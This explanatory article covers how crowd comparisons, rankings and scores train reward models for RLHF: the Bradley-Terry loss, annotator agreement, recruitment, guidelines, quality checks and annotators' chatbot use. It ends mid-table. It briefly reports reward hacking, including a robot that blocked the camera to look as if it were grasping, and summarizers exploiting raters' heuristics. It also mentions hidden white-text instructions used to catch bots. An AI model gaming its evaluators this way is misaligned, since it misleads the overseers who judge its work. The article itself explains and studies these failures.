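# Collecting Comparisons, Rankings, Scores and Corrections from Crowds to Train Reward Models

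## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would approve of the response. Developers use it to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that earn higher numbers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In textbook cases a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as the score of a game, but in RLHF the reward is learned from the feedback of annotators. These are paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users who compare, rank, score, correct or mark up responses.

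*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts paired with good answers so that it follows instructions. Annotators then judge the model's responses, and the developers fit the reward model to those judgments. Next, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favor the kind that scored well.

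The reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. Developers replace the original layer, which predicts the next word, with a small "head" that turns the network's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest head multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results.

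During the reinforcement learning stage the developers do not maximize the reward alone. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy that drifts far enough will find responses that people dislike and the reward model overrates, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose latest edition dates from November 2026, describes much of the research on RLHF training as a question of how to spend a "KL budget".

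### Why people judge instead of writing a rule

Writing the reward by hand works when the goal is easy to state. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty on control effort. Handwriting a reward works much less well for a robot that should scramble an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that this reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and that nobody knows how to write it. The paper adds that a rough version tends to produce behavior that scores well without doing what the person wanted.

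The researchers' best-known demonstration was training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which took about 900 comparisons of short video clips and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. This was a single task, and the researchers both did the judging and wrote the reward function, so it is more an illustration than a measurement of how the two methods compare.

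In the fine-tuning stage, developers have people write ideal answers and train the policy to imitate them. But telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, counts this among the main reasons the method works. People cannot give the rewards live because the policy needs far too many of them. The backflipping robot went through some 70 hours of simulated experience, and a reward model trained on an hour of human judgment supplied the rewards for all of it.

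The drawback is that the reward model does not learn what annotators fail to see. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved.

### One prompt, three answers

Take a prompt that asks when the Eiffel Tower was finished and how tall it is, and three answers:

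- Answer A: 1889, 330 m.
- Answer B: 1889, 230 m.
- Answer C: 1899, 230 m.

A has both facts right, B has the height wrong, and C has both wrong. Suppose their true scores are 2, 1 and 0, one point for each correct fact. Annotators never see these scores, which serve as a known truth for checking what a given kind of feedback can recover.

A programmer could write a rule for this prompt that searches the answer for "1889" and "330". The rule would reject a correct answer that gave the height in feet, and it would be useless for the next prompt, which might ask for a letter of condolence. An annotator can judge both the answer in feet and the letter. A careful annotator's response would depend on the feedback format, which is the kind of judgment the developers ask for.

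| Feedback format | Record for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A over B; A over C; B over C (three separate judgments) |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C |
| Score, from 1 to 5 | A: 5; B: 3; C: 1 |
| Correction | A: unchanged; B: "1889, 330 m"; C: "1889, 330 m" |
| Error mark | A: none; B: "230 m"; C: "1899" and "230 m" |

The comparison "A over B" doesn't record the reason for the preference, which is the height. The comparisons and the ranking don't even show that B contains an error, since three error-free answers could produce the same record if some were better written than others. Scores separate good answers from bad ones, provided that annotators mean the same thing by a 3. Corrections and error marks locate the faults but don't show how much each one matters. Some comparison interfaces also collect preference strength, such as whether A is slightly or much better.

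Each format needs its own training loss, the quantity that training drives down. The loss for comparisons is the one to understand first, since the usual loss for rankings, from the Plackett-Luce model, extends it. (Scores can go through ordinary regression.)

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, long before anyone wanted to train a chatbot. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks between two items with probabilities in proportion to their strengths:

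P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A network can output any number, negative ones included, so it is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

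In the example, A's true score is 1 higher than B's, so A wins the comparison with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Under the model, about 27 annotators in 100 would therefore prefer B, even though A is better. A's true score is 2 higher than C's, so A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

To train the network, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single judgments. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. For one comparison that gives

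loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and the training loss is the average of this over all comparisons. When an annotator has preferred A to B and the network's scores are the true ones, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. For A over C it is 0.127. A fresh network that gives A and B the same score has a loss of 0.693 on the pair, and one that has them the wrong way round, with A at 1 and B at 2, has a loss of 1.313.

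Each judgment for A pushes the reward gap between A and B up, and each judgment for B pushes it down, with a force of one minus the probability that the network gave to that judgment. At a gap of 1, the force is 0.269 for a judgment for A and 0.731 for a judgment for B. If 73.1% of the annotators choose A and 26.9% choose B, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. If everyone chose A, nothing would push the gap down and it would keep growing. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often annotators disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

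The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not affect the probabilities or the loss. With scores of 102, 101 and 100, the probabilities are still 0.731 and 0.881, and the loss on the first pair is still 0.313. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 2 for an answer about the Eiffel Tower and 5 for a poem therefore do not show that the poem was better. More data would not determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities, and doubling the original scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises A's chance against B from 0.731 to 0.881.

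Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every reward score, so Christiano and colleagues normalized their model's outputs to an average of zero. The choice of constant doesn't affect policy training, because it shifts the average reward of every possible policy by the same amount. It does cause problems when someone treats the raw score as a grade and, for example, discards every response below zero.

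The formula rests on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. Real data often violate these assumptions, according to the guide. Misclicks are a small example, and easier to correct for than the other violations. Under the formula, A's chance of winning approaches 1 as its lead grows, but people misclick even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators choose at random one time in ten, which would lower A's chance against B from 0.731 to 0.708 and cap every probability at 0.95.

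### Measuring agreement between annotators

How far annotators agree is the usual first check on their work. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all comparisons. An agreement coefficient corrects for that. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

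Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose the response on the left 45 times and both choose the one on the right 35 times, so they agree on 80%. The first annotator chose left 60 times in all and the second 50 times. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the pairs. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

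Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha's expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels differ. In the example the pool holds 110 lefts and 90 rights, two random draws differ 49.7% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.497 = 0.598, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can weight disagreements by size. On a five-point scale with squared distances, a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and discard data below 0.667.

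Those cut-offs are severe for preference data because even two annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly will often disagree. They both choose A over B with probability 0.731² and both choose B with probability 0.269², so they agree only 61% of the time. They agree 79% of the time when comparing A and C. Low agreement may mean that the annotators were careless or that the responses were close in quality.

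### From Atari games to assistants

Researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep networks in 2017. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, spending three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 comparisons, agents on eight robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned most of the games to some degree. They beat agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert.

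Their training ran as a loop in which the policy acted, people compared its latest clips and the reward model updated, all at the same time. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with recorded human play, which helped in games that demand a lot of exploration.

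In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked university students to judge 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students gave scores from 1 to 5, and another fourteen compared translations in pairs. Alpha between annotators was 0.23 for the scores and 0.24 for the comparisons, low enough to discard the data by the usual cut-offs. But a reward model trained on the scores, averaged over annotators, improved the translation system by 1.1 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. This shows that individually unreliable labels can still be useful in bulk, although the gain was modest compared with the up to 7 points that training on actual reference translations could add.

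*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to general language models. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the style of a text. With 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The annotators liked these summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that the policy was exploiting the annotators' simple heuristics for judging them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a follow-up with a larger and better dataset, produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written references.

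OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the method to instructions of every kind, using 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. ChatGPT then used the same methods with slightly different data collection. Direct preference optimization (2023) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It computes a score for each response from the policy's probabilities and uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. The one term in the score that can't be computed is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

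RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers increasingly use the result of the check as the reward. For other prompts, some developers have a language model grade responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. A rubric for the Eiffel Tower prompt would have one line for the year and one for the height.

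Language models also make many of the comparisons that people once made. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first large documented case, in which a model chose the better of two responses according to a written principle. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. (In 2017 the Atari comparisons cost less than a cent each at the US minimum wage, but comparing two-second clips of a game such as Pong takes little skill.) Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is right, the errors in AI labels are harder to remove, because averaging over many labels removes noise but not a shared bias.

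Developers have therefore kept using both human and AI feedback. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models on a mix of the two, and some research favors sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert recommends that newcomers begin with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human data later. He writes that companies across the industry regard their human data as a substantial competitive advantage, which may be why so little of it is public. The proportions of human and AI feedback that the leading laboratories use are unknown, and in 2026 Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

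## Recruiting annotators and preparing the task

Developers determine much of what a reward model can learn before they collect any labels, when they choose the annotators, select the responses to be labeled, and write the instructions.

### Who judges

Open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific are the quickest source of annotators, since anyone who meets a study's entry conditions can take a task. They are also cheap. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid survey-takers on both the equivalent of $15 an hour. Crowd workers can judge which of two condolence letters is kinder or look up the height of the Eiffel Tower, but most cannot find the bug in a long program.

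Unpaid volunteers built Open Assistant (2023), which was for some time the only general preference dataset in several languages. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rate the quality of both Open Assistant and Anthropic's crowdsourced HH-RLHF (2022) as poor, which they attribute to weak models and loose checks on the annotators.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Candidates took a test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers'. With so few people, the researchers could answer questions one by one in a chat room. The drawback is that the reward model learned the preferences of such a small group.

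Larger projects usually go through vendors, companies that recruit, train and pay annotators on a developer's behalf. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), a dataset of written feedback and edits from NVIDIA, used two vendors to recruit over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, STEM and coding tasks, and the other vendor, Translated, supplied them for tasks in languages other than English. STEM and coding annotators needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer. The mix of countries varied by task, with the United States accounting for 57% of the general feedback but only 25% of the coding feedback. India supplied 20% of the coding feedback and Egypt 15%.

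The choice of vendor may affect the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference collects comparisons of the same kind of responses from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better", while Translated's judgments clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments. They add that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

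Specialists cost the most. AI Productivity, a news site, lists rates at the recruiting company Mercor of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $45 for a social media marketer. Annotators on Mercor's projects for Meta earned $21 an hour, later cut to $16. According to Business Insider, Mercor said in late 2025 that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, or about $50 each, so few of them can be working full days at the higher rates. Paying for a dermatologist is worthwhile only on prompts where a layperson could not tell which answer is better.

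A product's own users can provide feedback almost for free. Some chatbots occasionally show a user two responses and ask which is better, and many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users know what they meant by a prompt, whereas an annotator has to guess. But someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is presumably doesn't know, so they may well give a wrong answer a thumbs-up. Lambert writes that some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models.

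### What they judge

HelpSteer3's prompts came from real chatbot conversations in two datasets: ShareGPT, which ChatGPT users contributed to voluntarily, and WildChat, which has about a million conversations. For the general and STEM tasks, the researchers dropped prompts of fewer than ten characters, most of which were some form of "hello". They sorted the rest into about 4,400 topics and had a language model rate each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. Then they sampled evenly across topics, with extra weight on prompts rated 4 or 5.

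OpenAI can take prompts from its own users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. These prompts are fully realistic, but the users may not expect a stranger to read them. NVIDIA's annotators were told to skip any conversation that contained personal information.

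In other projects, annotators write the prompts while they chat with the model. Lambert relays a question from OpenAI co-founder John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Someone who expresses an opinion in a prompt may prefer the response that agrees with it. Having a different person judge would avoid this but make long conversations impractical, because the next turn depends on which response the judge picks.

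The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of prompts. Ideally, a developer would collect judgments of on-policy responses, meaning those written by the policy itself or a closely related model. (In reinforcement learning proper, the term covers only data from the latest version of the policy.) While the policy is being trained, the reward model has to score whatever it writes, so the reward model needs to be trained on similar responses.

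Suppose that the policy always gets the year right but often adds invented anecdotes about Gustave Eiffel. It will never write answer C, so the two comparisons that involve C train the reward model to penalize a mistake that the policy doesn't make. None of the three answers contains an anecdote, so the reward model has no example of an annotator rejecting one, and its score for such an answer is unreliable. If that score is too high, reinforcement learning will fill the policy's answers with anecdotes.

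On-policy data also goes out of date as the policy changes during training. The Pong agent that learned only to avoid losing points had this problem because all of its comparisons came from early clips. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected preference data in 14 stages.

It is less clear how much a developer loses by using other models' responses. Lambert cites research that found on-policy data particularly important, but he also calls the need for it "not well documented". Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference to run reinforcement learning on a Llama model, although the dataset's responses came from 17 models, none of them a Llama. Off-policy data can evidently work, though the researchers had no on-policy dataset of the same size to compare it with.

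### Writing the instructions

An annotator who has to pick the better answer needs to know what "better" means. NVIDIA published its guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference in full, and they rank five qualities:

1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness
3. coherence and clarity
4. length
5. complexity of language

The last two should usually count only when the responses tie on everything else. Within correctness, following the user's instructions comes first, then getting the facts right.

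Annotators weigh errors by the damage they do, not their number. The guidelines give an example in which a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The first response ranks higher despite its two errors because the user asked about the winner. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the user asks for both facts, so the height error in B counts in full.

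Annotators also record preference strength, which should be based on the gap between the two responses' helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. A gap of up to 1 means "slightly better", 1 to 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". If A scores 5 and B scores 3, the gap is 2, which fits both "better" and "much better". Under another rule, annotators should choose "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, so they must decide whether 100 missing meters are a major mistake. Two careful annotators could follow the rules and still disagree.

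Annotators could not mark a tie. If they saw no difference, they were supposed to rate the shorter response as slightly better, which slightly biases the data toward shorter responses. Length seems to have influenced their choices more often than the guidelines called for. Annotators justified each preference in a sentence or two, and 31% of these justifications contained words such as "concise" or "detailed". Some of those words probably refer to missing information rather than length itself.

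Helpfulness and truthfulness can also conflict, and annotators need to be told which comes first. OpenAI had InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one OpenAI used to test the policy. NVIDIA's guidelines cover the common case of a question with a false premise. If a user asks why the Eiffel Tower took until 1899 to finish, the annotator should generally prefer the response that corrects the date.

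Annotators skip some tasks altogether. NVIDIA's list includes prompts that:

- ask for medical, legal or financial advice
- ask for unsafe or copyrighted material
- depend on events after July 2024
- ask about the assistant itself
- need something the model cannot do, such as opening a web page

Skipping protects annotators and keeps out pairs they cannot judge fairly. But a reward model trained only on this data gets no direct evidence about how to answer a question on chest pain or when to refuse one about explosives.

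### Checks during collection

Some annotators don't follow the instructions. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had trained models for several companies said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably right for a lone saboteur. If 5% of annotators always picked the worse of two answers, the better one would win 69.5% of comparisons instead of 73.1%, and the fitted gap between their scores would shrink from 1 to 0.82, but the better answer would still rank higher. A larger group of saboteurs, or one concentrated in a specialty with few annotators, could do real damage.

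Developers first screen annotators. For the original HelpSteer dataset (2023), NVIDIA required a training course and trial assignments, and only those who passed could join the project. Once work starts, developers can check annotators by mixing in pairs whose better answer they already know. Suppose an annotator sees ten such pairs, without knowing which they are, and must get at least eight right. The table compares someone who clicks at random with a careful annotator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

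| Known-answer pairs | Random clicker passes | Careful annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs like A and C | 5% | 89% |
| Ten pairs like A and B | 5% | 47% |

Known-answer pairs should have an obvious winner, because a test that used close pairs would reject more than half of the careful annotators. Obvious pairs are good for catching people who are not reading, but they do little to distinguish competent annotators from excellent ones.

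Developers can also show the same pair twice, some time apart and with the two sides swapped. An annotator who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves every time, and one who clicks at random will do so half the time. Repeats share the weakness of known-answer questions. If a careful annotator's two choices were independent, they would match on A and B only 61% of the time, not much above the random clicker's 50%. In practice people are probably more consistent than that, because they remember the pair or have settled tastes. (Statistical models can go further and estimate an annotator's reliability from the ordinary labels.)

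A minimum time per task catches another kind of carelessness, since nobody can read two long answers and check a fact in three seconds. Its usefulness depends on how annotators are paid. If a comparison should take three minutes and the target wage is $15 an hour, a developer who pays by the item will offer 75 cents. Someone who clicks at random every ten seconds then earns $270 an hour, while someone who spends six minutes checking a fact earns $7.50. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly, so employers tend to combine it with surveillance.

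科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes an unemployed content marketer who interviewed with Mercor's AI interviewer and had to accept a background check and install monitoring software to take the job. The project stopped two days after she started, and the company cancelled it a few days later. When Mercor offered her another project, the introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this one too, she evaluated chatbot conversations until she could no longer stay awake.

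Her case is not unusual. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the Scale AI subsidiary Outlier and its competitors, reports that platforms reduce pay for overtime. In Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, a student does two hours of unpaid onboarding before his first task at Outlier. A rule that cuts pay for slow work discourages the fact-checking that annotators are told to do, though none of this proves that the labels are worse.

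### Buying labels in weekly batches

In Lambert's account of buying preference data, good vendors are short of annotators and put large or famous customers first. Some discount the first batches to win customers. Buyers have to book work on mathematics and code weeks ahead, and contract terms often forbid them to release the data openly. Lambert writes that some vendors delivered the agreed data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

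His example is a small contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. That buys 500,000 labels at a dollar each, or 50,000 prompts at ten dollars each. In the first weeks, the developers read each delivery, find where annotators misunderstood the instructions, and revise the instructions. They expect to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

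That schedule works only if the developers can train on each batch as it arrives, which a team doing this for the first time often can't do. Such a team can't learn from the early batches how to correct the later ones, and annotators spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a finished model.

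### Annotators who hand the work to a chatbot

Annotators who are paid for their own judgment may submit a chatbot's instead. The best-known early measurement of this is from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues had MTurk workers summarize texts. They used a classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

Newer estimates of AI use differ enormously between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, either because they admitted to using AI or because their copying and pasting suggested it. All participants had an approval rate above 98% from earlier tasks, so a high approval rate did not rule out suspected AI use. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses,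 so some of them may have been working together.

A larger sample supports the Prolific figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% had pasted in answers or could not have typed what they submitted. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. The two results are compatible because someone who has used a chatbot once will not necessarily use it in every study.

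All of these figures come from tasks in which people write text. They don't measure how often annotators ask a chatbot which of two responses is better, because an annotator who does that just reads the chatbot's answer and clicks, without pasting anything into the form. The evidence on paid preference work is anecdotal. A contractor on OpenAI's projects told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, and Mercor says it removes anyone it catches.

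Chatbots undermine several of the usual checks. An annotator who consults one will pass most known-answer questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Agreement between annotators is also less reassuring, because two people who ask the same chatbot will almost always agree, even where it is wrong. The data would look cleaner to the developers but contain the chatbot's biases.

Completion time is less helpful for detecting AI use than researchers assume. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect text from crowds. Of 100 with experience of such work, 44 had seen AI-written answers, and 28 of those named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. Only 67% of the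 suspected users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that any current chatbot gets right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants let a chatbot write the text and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, signs of AI in an annotator's written justifications are a reason to distrust that annotator's preferences too.

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, though the change is too small to prove much. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked less well, since at least 27% of participants may still have used a chatbot and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests instructions in white text, which a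 person cannot see but a bot will follow, and questions that require watching a video.

Prolific introduced a check in May 2025 that looks for behavior such as pasting and switching tabs, and added another in February 2026 to detect AI agents posing as participants. The company says the first check is correct for about 98.7% of the people it flags, but works only for free-text questions, so it can't assess a preference given only as a click. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not made its checker available to external researchers.

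OpenAI's projects rely on human reviewers to identify annotators who use AI. According to internal documents that Cox obtained, reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the documents call unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They are also not allowed to tell annotators which clues they found. This probably catches lazy users better than careful ones, and an honest annotator with a polished style has little information to use in an appeal.

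Better pay might reduce the temptation to use chatbots, or it might only attract more people who use them to work faster. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered in 2026, is designed to test this by independently varying base pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties across 4,000 participants on several platforms.

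## Pairwise comparisons

### The comparison screen

A comparison screen shows an annotator a prompt, often with the preceding conversation, and two responses, and the annotator picks the better one. The developers decide the rest of the design, including the order of the responses, the number of options and whether the annotator has to give a reason. Lambert calls this design work more an art than a science, because there is little research on how small changes to a screen affect what annotators do.

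Anthropic's early interface let annotators chat with the model and choose between two replies, with space for notes and a rating of the whole conversation. Lambert reproduces two replies that ChatGPT showed him during ordinary use, which are so similar that choosing either would provide little information. In long conversations, developers usually collect preferences only on the last reply.

Response order should be random because position can influence the choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favored the response they read last.

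Suppose the second position adds 0.13 points to a response's score, roughly what those percentages would imply for two equally good responses. If A always appeared first against B, it would win 70.5% of comparisons instead of 73.1%, and more data would not correct the error. With random order, A wins 70.5% of the time in first place and 75.6% in second, for an average of 73.0%. Randomizing the order does not correct biases within a response, such as one Lambert mentions in which the opening has too much influence on the choice.

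Some developers also ask annotators to give a written reason for each comparison, which helps show what they paid attention to. NVIDIA gave the annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference little guidance on this, and they wrote about 100 words per comparison. According to a language model's classification, they discussed correctness in 61% of their reasons, length in 24%, and whether a response matched the user's style or opinions in only 1.4%. The last figure is weak evidence that flattery had no effect, since an annotator who falls for flattery is unlikely to write that down.

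Training on the reasons for each preference did not improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a reason and name the better response, and another to name only the better response. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs whose better response is known, the first scored 88.1% and the second 90.0%.

### Graded scales

The simplest interface has two buttons, one for each response. Many developers instead use a graded scale so that annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, and then reduced the ratings to a plain preference for training.

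HelpSteer2-Preference has seven options: three grades of preference in each direction, and one for rejecting both responses.

| Option | Recorded as | When the guidelines call for it |
|---|---|---|
| One response is slightly better | −1 or 1 | Both are equally correct, and the difference is minor or a matter of taste |
| One response is better | −2 or 2 | One is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
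| One response is much better | −3 or 3 | One is correct or follows the instructions, and the other does not |
| Neither response is valid | −100 | Both fail badly |

Negative numbers favor the first response. Under these rules, A is much better than B because A is correct and B is not. B and C are harder to compare. The guidelines limit "neither" to egregious failures, such as two responses that both get the time in Singapore wrong by many hours. An annotator could choose "neither" for B and C based on that example, but could also defend "B is better" because B has the right year. NVIDIA discards the "neither" labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a single one removes the whole pair, including any evidence that a correct year makes a response better.

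Developers do not always train on the grades they collect. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3 but used them to filter for clear cases, treating the top two grades as the same and discarding pairs with the bottom two.

### Whether to force a choice

The HelpSteer2-Preference scale has no tie option apart from "neither". Wang and colleagues left it out so that annotators would have to choose and would look for small differences. There is some evidence that these differences were real. The annotators had also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and when two responses had the same score, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. With a tie option, they would probably have recorded fewer of these distinctions.

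However, some annotators who had just picked a winner wrote in their reasons that the responses were equal. The rule also didn't eliminate ties, because NVIDIA averages several annotators' labels for each pair, and the average rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs. NVIDIA left those pairs out of training.

When annotators must choose between two responses that are about equally good, the harm depends on how they break the tie. If they choose at random and each pair gets many labels, half the labels raise the reward gap and half lower it, so the gap correctly settles at zero. With only one label per pair, the network trains on a random winner. If annotators all follow NVIDIA's rule of favoring the shorter response, every label moves the gap in the same direction, and a training loss that ignores preference strength counts each near-tie as a full win for the shorter response.

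A tie button avoids this, although annotators in a hurry can use it to skip the reading. Adding one also makes sense only if developers intend to train on ties, since otherwise they pay for labels they throw away.

### Three ways to use preference strength

Suppose an annotator calls A "better" than B, so that the preference strength m is 2. Developers can ignore m, subtract it inside the logistic function or multiply the loss by it:

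plain loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

margin loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for HelpSteer2-Preference. The table shows what each loss does when the network scores A one point above B. The last column is for the case where 73.1% of annotators call A "better" (m = 2) and the other 26.9% call B "slightly better" (m = 1).

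| Loss | Loss for the label "A is better" | Push on the gap | Where the gap settles |
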